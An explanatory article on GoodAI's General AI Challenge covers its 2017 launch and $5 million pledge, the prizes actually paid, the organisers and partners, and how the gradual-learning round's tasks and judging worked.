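# GoodAI's General AI Challenge: launch, prize fund and design

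## What was the General AI Challenge, and why did GoodAI launch it?

The General AI Challenge was a prize contest for research on artificial intelligence (AI). GoodAI, a company in Prague, opened it on 15 February 2017 and set aside $5 million for prizes over several years. GoodAI held two rounds, each with its own problem, prizes and rules. The first, in 2017, was a technical round on software agents that build new skills on old ones. The second, in 2018, was about the danger that developers racing to build advanced AI will neglect safety. Nearly everything on record about the contest's purpose comes from GoodAI and its founder, Marek Rosa, and their account of it changed over the first year.

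Rosa (2017), in *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, announced the opening on his blog and described the contest as one of many steps in GoodAI's mission to build general AI "as fast as possible". The first round, a six-month "warm-up", carried $50,000 in prizes. Participants in later rounds would receive the rest of the $5 million that he said GoodAI had "allocated". He hoped, with a smiley, "that we get to general AI before the money runs out". If no team passed the first test, GoodAI would probably run the round again with changed rules or tasks. This was slightly more cautious than the advance notice that Celeste shared on an online forum in *GoodAI General AI Challenge*, in which GoodAI said it believed the warm-up tasks were solvable in about six months.

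GoodAI used "general AI" to mean a machine with a human's range of skills. Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) set out the company's research principles in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*. They described a machine that can solve as many tasks as most people can, at least as accurately, and conceded that the notion was vague. Narrow AI, by contrast, is software that engineers design, train and tune for one task or a few closely related ones.

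Gradual learning means using skills already learned to learn new ones faster, without losing the old ones. In *General AI Challenge Round One*, GoodAI's technical paper on the contest, Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017) wrote that an agent that has mastered two tasks should solve a third in fewer steps than it would have without them. Keeping old skills means avoiding catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a system trains on a new one, which they described as a frequent failing of existing algorithms. An AI race is a competition to build advanced AI first, in which developers may neglect safety or keep the benefits to themselves.

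### Rosa, Keen Software House and GoodAI

Rosa is a Slovak programmer whose studio, Keen Software House, makes video games. Its best-known game, Space Engineers, had sold more than two million copies by early 2017. In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge*, an essay written three days after the launch, Rosa (2017) said he had wanted to build human-level AI since childhood. He reasoned that a successful game could pay for AI research, whereas going from AI to games "didn't make sense". GoodAI started in January 2014 with $10 million of his own money. That figure comes from Rosa's own biographical note, and Danaylov (2017) repeated it when introducing an interview with him, *GoodAI CEO Marek Rosa on the General AI Challenge*. Three years after it started, GoodAI had about 20 researchers, in three groups working on different designs for a general AI, and Rosa was handing over his active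 role in the studio to work on AI full-time.

Rosa chose AI over any other field because, he argued, general AI would speed up medicine, science and space exploration, while better medicine would not produce general AI. He concluded that every day without general AI is another day of struggling with problems it could help solve. This explains why GoodAI's mission includes the words "as fast as possible", and why a company with its own research teams would pay outsiders to work on the same problems.

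### The 2016 proposal

Rosa had talked about giving research problems to outsiders before the contest had a name. In AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI*, an interview from when GoodAI was still preparing its first research roadmap, he described each skill on the way to general AI as an open research problem that GoodAI could share among its own groups or "external researchers and hobbyists".

The contest goes back to *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, a position paper for a 2016 workshop at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In it, Rosa and Jan Feyereisl, a senior research scientist at GoodAI, complained that AI researchers specialise so narrowly that they lose sight of the field as a whole. One remedy they proposed was "a monetary stimulus to the AI community in the form of a competition". The competition would address one problem, gradual learning by agents with limited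 computing resources, in two stages. The first would settle the requirements, the specifications and a set of evaluation tasks. The second would produce an agent that met them, and the winner would receive "millions of $" from GoodAI and perhaps other investors.

The Challenge that Rosa launched a few months later kept the same problem and a prize fund of the same order of magnitude, but changed most of the rest. The money was now spread over many rounds, and gradual learning was the subject of only the first, which had one per cent of the fund. GoodAI wrote the specification and the tasks itself, so competitors entered at what had been the second stage. The framework document probably influenced the new design. In it, Rosa and Feyereisl listed among their next steps outsourcing open problems on GoodAI's roadmap and, separately, holding a gradual-learning competition in the first half of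 2017. The Challenge seems to combine those two plans. Its $50,000 warm-up round also let GoodAI find out whether its test worked without staking millions on it.

The news site Quartz gave a different account on launch day. It reported that the contest's roadmap came from a group of AI researchers at Facebook, including Tomas Mikolov and Marco Baroni, who had "found a home for their framework" by collaborating with GoodAI. The dates only partly fit this account, because GoodAI had proposed a gradual-learning contest in 2016, before the short treatise Quartz was referring to. The Facebook researchers clearly did supply the test bed, which consisted of CommAI-Env, an environment in which an agent exchanges text-like data with a program that sets it tasks, and a set of simple tasks on which GoodAI based its own.

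GoodAI had earlier voiced doubts about that kind of environment. In an appendix to the workshop paper, Rosa and Feyereisl compared CommAI-Env with the School for AI, a visual toy world that GoodAI was building for its own agents. They suspected that using language alone would make it harder to compare tasks and tell easy ones from hard ones. By the launch, Rosa was defending the choice with nearly the opposite argument, that people can easily see why one task builds on another in a text-like setting but not in something as noisy as a computer game. He added that the Challenge would reach that level of complexity "sooner or later".

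The workshop paper also announced the AI Roadmap Institute, which was to collect various groups' published plans for reaching general AI, put them into a common form and compare them to reveal gaps and dead ends. In the abstract of a talk listed by Aarhus University, Rosa divided these plans into research roadmaps, on how to get to general AI, and "Safety/Futuristic" ones, on how to keep humanity safe and what happens afterwards. The institute was closely tied to GoodAI, although Rosa and Feyereisl called it independent. GoodAI named Rosa as the institute's founder and Feyereisl as its executive director, and filled most of the other posts with GoodAI staff. Outside academics served as collaborators and advisers.

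The institute's motto, on GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* page, includes the phrase "accelerating the search for safe human-level artificial intelligence". GoodAI's *Events* page lists a session in Berlin on 10 May 2017 on how to get to general AI fast, and a workshop in Prague on 28 May on how to stop research from becoming a race in which safety is neglected in favour of quick deployment. The Prague topic became the subject of the Challenge's second round.

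### What GoodAI wanted from the contest

Rosa gave his reasons in the launch post. GoodAI had identified a set of open problems that it regarded as key milestones on the way to general AI, and its own teams were working on them. He wrote that "outsourcing" the problems to researchers, programmers and hackers could speed up the work. It could also diversify the research, which GoodAI was already trying to do in-house with its three competing groups. He also hoped to find "new talented colleagues" among the participants. He mentioned recruitment last, but it may have mattered more than that suggests to a company of about 20 researchers.

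The advance notice that Celeste passed on contains another aim, to "incentivize the community to focus on general intelligence topics". This aim is the closest to the 2016 idea of a monetary stimulus, and it remained in August 2017. Feyereisl and colleagues then defined the Challenge as an initiative to turn the wider AI community towards the problems of building more general machines, and did not mention recruitment.

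A reader of the launch post asked what would stop GoodAI from declaring that nobody had won and quietly keeping a working solution. George Mamakos replied for GoodAI that the company would have no exclusive right to submissions, that participants could publish their work wherever they liked, and that the evaluation tasks would become public after the judging.

Rosa and Feyereisl had warned in the framework that the problems on GoodAI's roadmap might be harder to hand out than they expected. Each skill was supposed to build on earlier ones, so even chess counted as unsolved unless a system had learned it gradually. An outsider working on a skill halfway up the roadmap might therefore need a copy of GoodAI's own AI to build on, and GoodAI might then struggle to combine the solutions it got back. Starting with gradual learning avoided some of this, since competitors could attempt it with an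 agent built from scratch, but the later milestones would have brought the problem back.

Two further aims appeared in public accounts only after the first round had ended. One is "citizen science", or research that members of the public help carry out. Rosa (2017) wrote in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* on 30 September that GoodAI had launched the contest "with the aim of using citizen science" to tackle problems in human-level AI. The launch post does not contain the phrase, but the appeal to programmers and hackers and the essay's mention of crowdsourcing the search already expressed the idea, so this looks like a new label for an old intention. GoodAI kept the label, and its current page on the contest, *General AI Challenge*, opens with "Global citizen science project".

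The aim of making general AI beneficial also came late, and it changed more than the Challenge's wording. In February Rosa wrote that general AI would help humanity, but didn't ask participants to do anything to ensure it. In September Rosa announced a coming round on the AI race and asked for practical steps that would "advance the development of beneficial general AI". GoodAI's *Gradual learning* page, from the same autumn, made this the goal of the whole Challenge, which was meant "to help solve all pieces of the puzzle", and treated the societal effects of AI as no less important than technical milestones. When the race round opened, Rosa (2018) invited people from all disciplines, reasoning that transformative AI would probably affect every part of society.

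GoodAI was already interested in safety before September 2017. It had promised a safety roadmap in its framework, and in the February essay Rosa listed unsolved problems such as how to stop a self-improving system once it has started. In an interview with Red Herring, he warned that competition might tempt developers to deploy a powerful AI before testing it properly. During 2017, GoodAI made safety part of the Challenge. This fits awkwardly with the original aim, because if a contest meant to bring general AI sooner works, it adds to the pressure that GoodAI asked people to relieve in the later round.

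### Why gradual learning came first

Rosa chose the first problem based on his view of intelligence. In the essay, he treats every problem as a search through possible solutions, and intelligence as a tool for finding the best available one with as few resources as possible. A skill is then a shortcut, or heuristic, that lets the searcher ignore most possible solutions. Simple skills combine into complex ones, and some skills improve the search for further skills. By keeping what it has learned, an agent shrinks each new search, which it might never finish if it always started from nothing.

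Rosa and Feyereisl illustrated this in the framework with a newborn who has to learn to get to the airport. She will almost certainly fail if she must find the whole solution at once, because there are far too many things she could try. If she first learns to crawl, then to walk and open doors, getting to the airport becomes feasible, even if her parents weren't thinking of airports when they taught her.

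The argument for putting gradual learning ahead of the other milestones is that general AI will need many properties, and an agent that reuses what it knows can acquire the others more easily. Feyereisl and colleagues are more cautious, calling gradual learning "likely a necessary pre-condition" for a broad set of skills. It was still a lot to ask of a warm-up. Rosa wrote in the launch post that gradual learning requires at least learning to learn, lifelong learning, learning without forgetting, transferring knowledge between tasks, and composing old knowledge into new.

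Rosa and Feyereisl also argued that teaching an agent skills would make it safer, because when given a goal it would probably use those skills and so be less likely to invent a harmful strategy. In their example, a child walks to the airport because learning to fly would be much harder. Their critical review of the framework acknowledged that flying might be the better way to travel, and that a child who already walks may never discover it. Relying on taught skills makes an agent more predictable but also risks missing better solutions, so much depends on the curriculum, the sequence of tasks that GoodAI would choose for the agent.

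### The countdown clock

Rosa would not commit to a date for general AI. "We could get there in 3 years or in 30 years," he wrote in the essay, though he expected it within the century. GoodAI's office nevertheless had a countdown clock, set up in 2016, which he said read 3,482 days and 11 hours. Counting from the essay's publication on 18 February 2017, the clock would run out around 1 September 2026, so it was probably set for ten years from 1 September 2016. Rosa said the clock was there to keep him and his team focused, so it was more of a goal than a forecast.

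Rosa's clock has now run out. In September 2026, Musser noted in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of AGI (artificial general intelligence, the more common name for general AI) had shifted since the time when only technical papers used the term. If the labs are right that general AI is imminent, the clock ran out somewhat before its arrival. How long before depends on the definition of general AI, which GoodAI itself called vague in 2016. Rosa (2026) mentioned neither general AI nor the clock in his 3 September post on *Marek’s Dev Diary*. He wrote about Space Engineers 2, whose computer-controlled characters could now alert their allies and retreat when hurt.

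## How much money was promised, who ran the contest, and how much was paid out?

GoodAI announced a fund of $5 million. Over the Challenge's two rounds, it offered $65,000 in prizes (1.3 per cent of the fund) and paid out $22,000 (0.44 per cent).

### The $5 million fund

At the launch, Rosa planned to distribute the "allocated" money "throughout the following years", but did not say how many rounds there would be or give dates for any after the first. In the notice that Celeste had shared before the launch, GoodAI expected to give the money out "during the next couple of years". RE•WORK's (2017) interview with Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer and the Challenge's director, described the fund as meant for the winners of "many rounds". RE•WORK, an events company, was also one of the contest's partners.

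Nothing in these announcements suggests that GoodAI put the money in a separate account or bound itself by contract to spend it. The prize fund was equal to half of the $10 million Rosa had invested in GoodAI, but GoodAI did not say whether it was part of that investment or separate.

GoodAI kept using the $5 million figure after the first round. In January 2018, when it had paid out $7,000, its announcement still described the Challenge as "giving away $5million in prizes in the coming years", as shared by Danaylov (2018) in *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*. Afanasjeva (2018) repeated the figure in similar words in *Solving the AI Race*, her slides for a conference that March. In its later summary of the contest, GoodAI wrote that the $5 million "was established for disbursement" and that the Challenge consisted of two rounds. A reader could easily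 conclude that GoodAI had paid out the whole sum.

At $50,000 a round, GoodAI would have needed 100 rounds to use up the fund. The next round's prizes were smaller, though GoodAI had presumably meant them to grow, since it called the first round a warm-up and had mentioned "millions of $" for a single winner in its 2016 proposal.

### Prizes offered and paid

The first round had quantitative prizes for agents that completed a secret set of tasks in the fewest steps and qualitative prizes for the designs that a jury found most promising. GoodAI announced only the total prize money for the second round.

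| Round and category | First | Second | Third | Offered | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual learning, quantitative | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Gradual learning, qualitative | $10,000 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $20,000 | $7,000 |
| Solving the AI Race | – | – | – | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Both rounds | | | | $65,000 | $22,000 |

The first round had no winner in either category, but the jury split the $7,000 second prize for the best idea among four finalists, or $1,750 each if the shares were equal. This was in effect a consolation prize, although Martin Poliak, answering for GoodAI in the comments under the launch post, had told a reader in March 2017 that there wouldn't be any. According to GoodAI, Andreas Ipp, the finalist with the most points from the jury, also received an NVIDIA graphics card.

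The second round paid out its full $15,000. Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, reported that six of the 59 entries shared it. GoodAI's *Round results* page gives $3,000 for each top solution and $2,000 for each runner-up, but it lists four top solutions and three runners-up, which would total $18,000. The page lists David Klimek's entry in both groups by mistake. Among the top solutions, his entry appears above the biography of a different David, who co-wrote another winning entry. Without that duplicate, each group has three entries and the prizes total $15,000.

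In September 2017 Rosa announced that the gradual-learning round would continue in 2018, and in July 2018 he called the race round "just the first stage" of GoodAI's work on the problem. GoodAI counts only two rounds in its own summary, so neither plan seems to have led to another round with prizes. GoodAI gave no reason there for stopping.

### The Animal-AI Olympics and the GoodAI Grants

Two later projects might have drawn on the fund. One was the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, which tested AI agents on tasks from research on animal intelligence, such as finding food that has rolled out of sight. Researchers from Cambridge, Imperial College London and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence organised it, with GoodAI as a partner. Early in 2019 IEEE Spectrum reported prizes of $10,000 without saying who funded them. By May the prize pool had tripled to $30,000, and GoodAI's *Animal-AI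 Olympics, training environment released!* (2019) credited the increase to Amazon's cloud service AWS, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and a Japanese non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. One of the organisers later told Digital Trends that the prizes were worth $32,000, including $10,000 in AWS credit.

It is unclear whether GoodAI paid the original $10,000. Its *Animal olympics results* page, which is one of the Challenge's pages, describes GoodAI as "proud to support" the competition but doesn't mention money. The organisers' own paper, *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges only a grant from the Leverhulme Trust. It also omits AWS, which did contribute, so the omission of GoodAI is weak evidence that GoodAI paid nothing. If GoodAI paid the $10,000 from the Challenge's fund, total spending would rise to $32,000,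 or 0.64 per cent of the fund.

In August 2020 GoodAI (2020) announced the GoodAI Grants, a $300,000 fund for outside researchers whose work could advance Badger, its design for an AI made up of many small agents that learn together. GoodAI did not mention the Challenge or its $5 million in the announcement. The Czech Technical University (2020) reported that the first grant, $24,000, went to a group there under Tomas Mikolov, who had sat on the Challenge's first jury. That grant was more than the Challenge had paid out in two rounds.

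VentureBeat reported that nine projects had received a total of more than $650,000 by 2021, all of it from Rosa. GoodAI now puts the total at $900,000 and is not offering new grants. VentureBeat described Rosa's 2017 pledge and the grants as separate, which is probably right. Even if GoodAI had paid every grant from the Challenge's fund, the grants would have used about 18 per cent of it.

The grants suggest that Rosa was still interested in paying outsiders. One aim of Badger was for agents to reuse what they had learned in earlier tasks, which was also the subject of the Challenge's first round. But with grants, GoodAI could choose the researchers and pay them in half-yearly instalments while they worked, whereas in a contest it could pay only at the end and only for the entries it received.

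### A pool and a fixed purse

The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE also advertised $5 million and ran in the same period. XPRIZE, a foundation that holds large prize contests, opened it in June 2016 to teams using AI on social problems of their choosing. IEEE Computer Society's *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE* (2017), a notice from the month before the Challenge opened, already allocates the full $5 million, with $3 million, $1 million and $500,000 for the three finalists in 2020 and another $500,000 for milestone prizes in 2017 and 2018. The pandemic delayed the end of the contest to June 2021. According to XPRIZE's *AI to solve global issues* page, Zzapp Malaria then received the $3 million, and the other two finalists received the advertised amounts.

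More than 150 teams registered at the start, so a team that considered itself average could value its chance at the three main prizes at about $30,000, for up to four years of work. Most teams would win nothing, but XPRIZE's judges compared the teams with one another, so somebody was very likely to win.

An entrant in the General AI Challenge could make this calculation only for the current round. An agent had to finish every task to win a quantitative prize, and no agent did, so GoodAI paid nothing in that category. Entrants could win some of the other $4.95 million only if GoodAI held more rounds, on problems that suited them, and awarded prizes. GoodAI eventually paid out $15,000 of that money, all of it for written proposals about the AI race. It held no later round in which a programmer could enter a learning agent after spending six months on it.

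Releasing the money round by round let GoodAI change the rules after each round, and let entrants join for a few months without committing to years of work. Andrés del Campo Novales, a software engineer at Microsoft in Denmark, found the contest two months before the deadline and spent about 150 hours of his spare time on it. An equal share of the $7,000 would have paid him just under $12 an hour. He was delighted, and the money was perhaps unimportant to a hobbyist. A research group with salaries to pay would have needed better odds or bigger prizes, and could not have known whether either would come.

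### Organisers, advisers and partners

GoodAI funded, organised and helped to judge the contest. In the first round, its staff tested the agents, drew up the shortlist and voted as jurors alongside four outsiders. In the second, GoodAI named Rosa as one of five judges. The outside judges in both rounds came from the Challenge's advisory board, whose members GoodAI lists on its website. There is no sign that the board had any say over the $5 million.

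On launch day Quartz mentioned board members from New York University and NVIDIA. The announcement of the race round also listed members from Facebook, Microsoft, the Chinese internet company Tencent and the telecoms company O2. GoodAI's *Team, partners and supporters* page, which dates from after the board had grown, has 20 names. Several of these people worked more on policy and ethics than on programming, including Miles Brundage of the University of Oxford, Irakli Beridze of the United Nations' centre for AI and robotics, and Virginia Dignum, who directed an institute at TU Delft on designing technology around human values. GoodAI probably recruited some of them for the race round. Six of the 20 worked for organisations that were also partners of the contest.

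The partners contributed services and equipment:

- Microsoft's Czech and Slovak branch gave participants free use of its Azure cloud computing service, so that people without powerful computers of their own could train agents.
- NVIDIA provided the graphics card for the special prize, as well as scientific advice and publicity.
- Araya, a Tokyo company working on artificial consciousness, coordinated the Challenge in Japan. It also organised opening meetups in Tokyo and New York, where people could form teams.

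Rosa counted 15 main partners by the end of the first round. Most of the others, such as RE•WORK and the news site SlovakStartup, helped with events or publicity. GoodAI did not credit any of them with adding to the prize fund.

### Who would own the solutions

GoodAI had no single rule on who owned the solutions. Its *Get involved* page listed options for different rounds, ranging from the public domain to "split/shared ownership between champions and organizers". RE•WORK reported that first-round winners would be free to share their solutions under an open licence. In the second round, entrants gave GoodAI permission to publish their entries online.

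A reader asked under the launch post what would stop GoodAI from quietly keeping a working solution, and also worried that it might take credit for an entrant's work. George Mamakos confirmed in his reply that entrants were free to publish, which adequately addressed the worry about credit. It did less to protect an entrant from being denied the prize, because publishing the work would prove whose it was but wouldn't get the entrant paid. Mamakos's promise to release the evaluation tasks would have helped more, since anyone could then have run an agent on them and checked the verdict.

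GoodAI kept this promise only in part. After the first round, it published the tasks that at least one agent had solved and held back the rest for a repeat round planned for 2018, so entrants couldn't check their failures on the harder tasks. The repeat round doesn't seem to have taken place. GoodAI did put white papers by three of the four finalists online, two of them with code, so outsiders could examine some of the best entries.

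### Participation

GoodAI's overall figures are 698 registrations, 56 countries and 72 submissions. The submission total matches the counts for the two rounds, 13 in the first and 59 in the second. The second round had 194 registrations, which leaves 504 for the first, consistent with Rosa's "over 500". Anyone who registered for both rounds was probably counted twice, so the number of people may be lower than 698.

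The number of countries is less certain. Rosa had already given 56 for the first round alone, and the second round drew registrations from 41. Either all 41 were among the 56, or GoodAI never updated the total.

The second round, the race round, drew about one submission for every three registrations, compared with one for every 39 in the first round. A two-page summary was enough to enter the race round, whereas competing for the quantitative prize meant building a working agent.

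## How did the technical round work, and how was it judged?

In the gradual-learning round, an agent worked through a series of tasks by exchanging single characters with CommAI-Env. GoodAI tested eight agents on a secret series of tasks. None finished it, and the best completed nearly a quarter.

Entrants had until 23:59 on 14 August 2017 to submit their code and a white paper explaining it. They could submit several solutions, as long as these differed significantly. GoodAI evaluated the entries over the next month and announced the results on 30 September.

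### The environment and the tasks

At each step, the environment sends the agent one byte of data (eight bits, enough for one character) and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and the agent sends one byte back. Facebook's original version exchanged single bits. Feyereisl and colleagues switched to bytes to make the agent's messages easier to interpret and the tasks simpler, though this gave up some flexibility. The agent gets no signal when one task ends and another begins, so it has to work out from the characters and rewards that the rules have changed. It also can't ask to go back to an earlier task.

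The harder tasks, called mini-tasks, come from a set in *CommAI* (Baroni, Joulin and colleagues, 2017), published shortly before the launch. In each one, the environment gives the agent a description of a set of strings in simplified English, and the agent must either check whether a given string belongs to the set or produce one that does. For the description "AB or CD", the string ABAB is correct. For "HL and RM and BT", the string must contain all three pairs and nothing else. If the agent answers wrongly, the environment gives it a correct answer. The tasks start with a single group of letters and then add "or", "and" and "not". An agent that can already check a string against several alternatives should need less practice to check that all of them appear.

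Baroni and colleagues conjectured that the machine-learning methods of the time could not solve these tasks without "astronomical amounts of training examples". GoodAI had been much more optimistic in its advance notice, calling the warm-up solvable in about six months. But its researchers described the mini-tasks as "tremendously complex" for an agent that has no human background knowledge and rarely gets a reward, so they wrote simpler micro-tasks for agents to start with, each meant to teach one skill that the mini-tasks require. In the simplest, the agent only has to find the correct character and keep sending it.

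Because a programmer could solve tasks this simple by building the answers into the agent, GoodAI evaluated the agents on different tasks from the public ones. Feyereisl and colleagues warned entrants that the public curriculum was only one example of what an agent might face, and that they might have to write more training curricula themselves.

### How an agent passed a task

An agent meets each task through instances, which are versions of the task with the details filled in. Checking strings made of AB and checking strings made of LK are two instances of one task. The README in the General AI Challenge code repository and the algorithms in the technical paper describe the same procedure:

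1. The environment picks an instance at random and starts asking questions.
2. Each correct answer adds one to a count, and a wrong answer sets the count back to zero. By default, the agent needs ten correct answers in a row.
3. If the agent gets there within a "soft limit", the instance counts as a success. After the soft limit, the agent can go on practising, but solving the instance no longer counts.
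4. At the "hard limit", the environment ends the instance and starts another one from the same task.
5. After a set number of successful instances in a row, the agent moves on to the next task.

The environment sets both limits while the instance is running. Once it has shown the agent everything needed to answer perfectly, it allows 50 more questions by default before the soft limit. For example, if an agent had seen enough after 20 questions, the soft limit would come at question 70 and the hard limit at about question 140. An agent is very unlikely to pass by luck because it must give ten correct answers in a row, and guessing among four characters would get any particular ten answers right about once in a million times.

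Feyereisl and colleagues described three levels of learning, which the simplest micro-task illustrates. Within one instance, the agent might discover that the right character is K. Over many instances, it can learn that there is always one right character, and that a good strategy is to try each character until one earns a reward, then repeat it. In the next task, it can reuse that strategy.

When an agent is stuck on an instance, the hard limit moves it to another instance of the same task. An agent that could not learn the first task would therefore get new instances of it until time ran out, even if it might have managed a later task.

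### The formal conditions

The technical paper measures learning in steps. Write $\varrho(\alpha, T)$ for the number of steps that agent $\alpha$ takes to pass task $T$, and add a subscript for the tasks it has already learned. An agent shows gradual learning if

$$\varrho(\alpha_{(T_1,T_2)}, T_3) < \varrho(\alpha, T_3),$$

so that having learned tasks 1 and 2 saves it steps on task 3. It avoids catastrophic forgetting if

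$$\varrho(\alpha_{(T_1,T_2,T_3)}, T_2) \le c \cdot \varrho(\alpha_{(T_1,T_2)}, T_2),$$

meaning that once it has learned task 3, passing task 2 again takes at most $c$ times as many steps as it did before.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent needs 20,000 steps to pass task 3 from scratch but only 4,000 after learning tasks 1 and 2, so it meets the condition for gradual learning. Before learning task 3, it can pass task 2 again in 400 steps. Afterwards it needs 600, or 1.5 times as many, so it meets the condition on forgetting if $c$ is at least 1.5. If learning task 3 had wiped out most of what the agent knew about task 2, it might have needed 3,000 steps, or 7.5 times as many as before.

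Both conditions are fairly weak. Feyereisl and colleagues call $c$ "some constant of the agent" and set no maximum, so the forgetful agent would also pass with a $c$ of 7.5. The condition for gradual learning ignores the number of steps taken on earlier tasks. If tasks 1 and 2 had taken 50,000 steps, the agent would still meet it, although going straight to task 3 would have been quicker. Feyereisl and colleagues acknowledge that meeting this condition does not guarantee that gradual learning has occurred. The quantitative prize was stricter in one respect, because it counted an agent's steps over the whole evaluation curriculum, though not those taken in training before submission.

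The comparison also depends on how well the tasks build on each other. Feyereisl and colleagues proposed measuring this with tools from physics. Their method groups together all past exchanges that lead to the same expectations about what comes next, and treats each group as one state. A task's complexity is the entropy of these states, or roughly how many bits about the past an ideal predictor has to remember. Four equally likely states would give two bits. The researchers drew simplified state diagrams for a few tasks but left calculating complexity, and using it to build better curricula, for later work. For this round, GoodAI relied mainly on its own judgement that the tasks increased in difficulty in small, useful steps.

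### Could small tasks teach the big ones?

In March 2017 Frank Buss, a programmer, wrote a long comment under Rosa's launch post about the hardest examples in the contest's specification, which included evaluating formulas and answering questions about a world of blocks. He did not see how micro-tasks could teach an agent to read a hexadecimal number, add two numbers or declare a variable. If an agent's programmer had to build in such concepts, success would depend on guessing which ones the secret tasks required. He suspected that writing micro-tasks that could teach them would be harder than writing the agent, and he asked GoodAI to provide a set.

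Buss also objected to the feedback. He argued that people learn from examples, definitions and asking questions, whereas an agent in the Challenge had to find the rule from what he called a "one-bit reward". (The reward had three values, but this hardly affects his point.) He compared the task to looking for a needle "in a universe-size haystack". He had tried the simplest micro-task himself and failed, then understood it as soon as he read the code. He predicted that nobody would write a program that solved all the tasks.

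In his reply, Martin Poliak, one of the GoodAI researchers who wrote the tasks, agreed that designing the right curriculum was "half of the problem" and admitted that GoodAI had no curriculum leading to the examples Buss had asked about. But he promised that the evaluation tasks would advance in small steps, and said the blocks examples would involve simple questions and keeping track of the blocks, with no complex planning. The more advanced public tasks gave feedback in the text as well as through the reward, and GoodAI wanted agents to discover for themselves where that feedback was and how to read it.

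As further evidence, Poliak said that GoodAI had tried the curriculum on people. Some didn't get through the initial tasks, but each task was solved by at least one person. This is weak evidence that a machine could do it because, as Poliak pointed out, people's biases made the advanced tasks easier for them. A person who sees the words "verify" and "true" already has a good idea of what to do. Buss then put a version of the tasks on a web page so that anyone could try them.

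José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Technical University of Valencia and one of the Challenge's advisers, defended the bare environment in an article that Rosa (2017) previewed in *A blogpost about how the General AI Challenge is different from other AI challenges*. He was mainly concerned with measuring how much an agent carries over from one task to the next. This would be hard in a visual world, where an agent might find it harder to cope with new wallpaper in an otherwise identical task than with a slightly different task in the same room. He also liked that the agent reads and writes the same 256 byte values, because it could start with simple operations such as copying its input and combine them into more complex ones.

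*Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues nearly the opposite about CommAI. A one-dimensional stream can carry an image, but the agent then has to rediscover that the image has two dimensions, which is difficult and distracts from the general learning the environment is meant to isolate. GoodAI's change from bits to bytes dealt with a small part of this problem, since agents no longer had to learn where one character ended and the next began.

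Hernández-Orallo could be right that a bare environment makes gradual learning easier to measure, and Buss could also be right that it makes learning harder. Buss's worry seems more pressing for a warm-up, because an agent has to learn something before anyone can measure how much of it carries over.

### The evaluation and the jury

Eight of the 13 submissions included agents. For the quantitative prize, each agent had 24 hours on GoodAI's chosen hardware to pass the secret curriculum, which GoodAI made by modifying and extending the public one.

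One modification was a "scrambler", which GoodAI added to encourage general solutions. GoodAI later considered adding the scrambler to a repeat of its tests on people, "to remove many of the human biases from the tasks", so it probably replaced recognisable characters with arbitrary ones. If so, an agent would gain nothing from being programmed with the meaning of a full stop or the word "true". GoodAI said the scrambler made the evaluation significantly harder, and ran the agents both with and without it for comparison.

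The most successful agent completed almost 25 per cent of the tasks. Agents had to pass each task to reach the next, so the best agent presumably got stuck about a quarter of the way through. Some submissions spent the whole 24 hours on the first task.

Buss's prediction was correct, though the result only partly supports his reasons. If the agents got stuck early, they never reached anything like hexadecimal numbers, so the contest didn't test whether micro-tasks can teach such concepts. His complaint that even the simplest tasks gave an agent too little information fits the result better.

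All 13 submissions remained eligible for the qualitative prize. Some GoodAI staff first read the white papers without looking at how the agents had performed, and GoodAI shortlisted six. The four best-scoring papers came from entrants who had also submitted agents, and those agents had outperformed the rest. This suggests that the readers could recognize a promising design from its description, though with so few entries it could be partly chance.

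The final jury consisted of Pavel Kordik of the Czech Technical University, Alison Lowndes of NVIDIA, Tomas Mikolov of Facebook, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and members of the GoodAI team. They considered the papers, the agents' results on the secret curriculum and some additional tests of gradual learning. Each juror voted for three solutions by awarding points from 0 to 3. Four solutions stood out, but the jury found them closely comparable and wanted more work before it would accept that any of them was on track to a robust way of learning gradually. It therefore named no winner and split the second prize among the four finalists:

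- Dan Barry, a former NASA astronaut who had founded a robotics company. He said the work had already produced results he could apply to robots.
- Andrés del Campo Novales, the Microsoft engineer who had entered in his spare time. He had earlier written a chatbot that learned conversation patterns, and he said his entry was "not yet what I wanted it to be".
- Andreas Ipp, a physicist at TU Wien who simulated the matter produced in heavy-ion collisions.
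- Susumu Katayama, an assistant professor at the University of Miyazaki. He had spent 15 years on software that writes programs from examples of what they should do, and hoped to reach human-level AI that way.

Katayama was the only one of the four whose main job was AI research. Rosa had appealed to programmers and hackers as well as researchers, and the programmers and hackers did at least as well as the professional researchers who entered. The result may also mean that few established AI groups thought the contest worth entering.

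### GoodAI's lessons

GoodAI published a list of changes it wanted to make. It was considering a leaderboard with automatic evaluation to keep entrants motivated, and staged evaluation, so that only agents that reached a certain task would get the full 24 hours. It also decided to restrict the interface to printable characters, because the 256 values that Hernández-Orallo had welcomed had caused entrants unnecessary technical trouble.

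Instances would also run longer, since some early tasks had switched to a new instance sooner than entrants wanted. GoodAI said that learning from limited data "was not the point of the challenge", although its evaluation favoured faster learners. This was a retreat from the launch post, where Rosa had listed using less training data among the criteria for a better agent.

These changes would have made the test fairer and less frustrating, but they didn't address Buss's main question of whether the curriculum taught what the later tasks required.

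GoodAI also decided to judge future programming rounds only by objective tests, without a jury. It wanted to be as objective and transparent as possible, and had found it harder than expected to judge technical proposals from limited information. Under this rule, the 2017 round would have paid out nothing. The jury was useful because it gave four people a reason to continue. If every agent fails an automatic test at an early stage, the results give little indication of which design is worth pursuing, unless the organisers also credit partial progress.

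### The repeat planned for 2018

Rosa announced that the round would continue in 2018, citing feedback from participants and the finalists' eagerness to improve their agents. GoodAI called the next attempt "part II".

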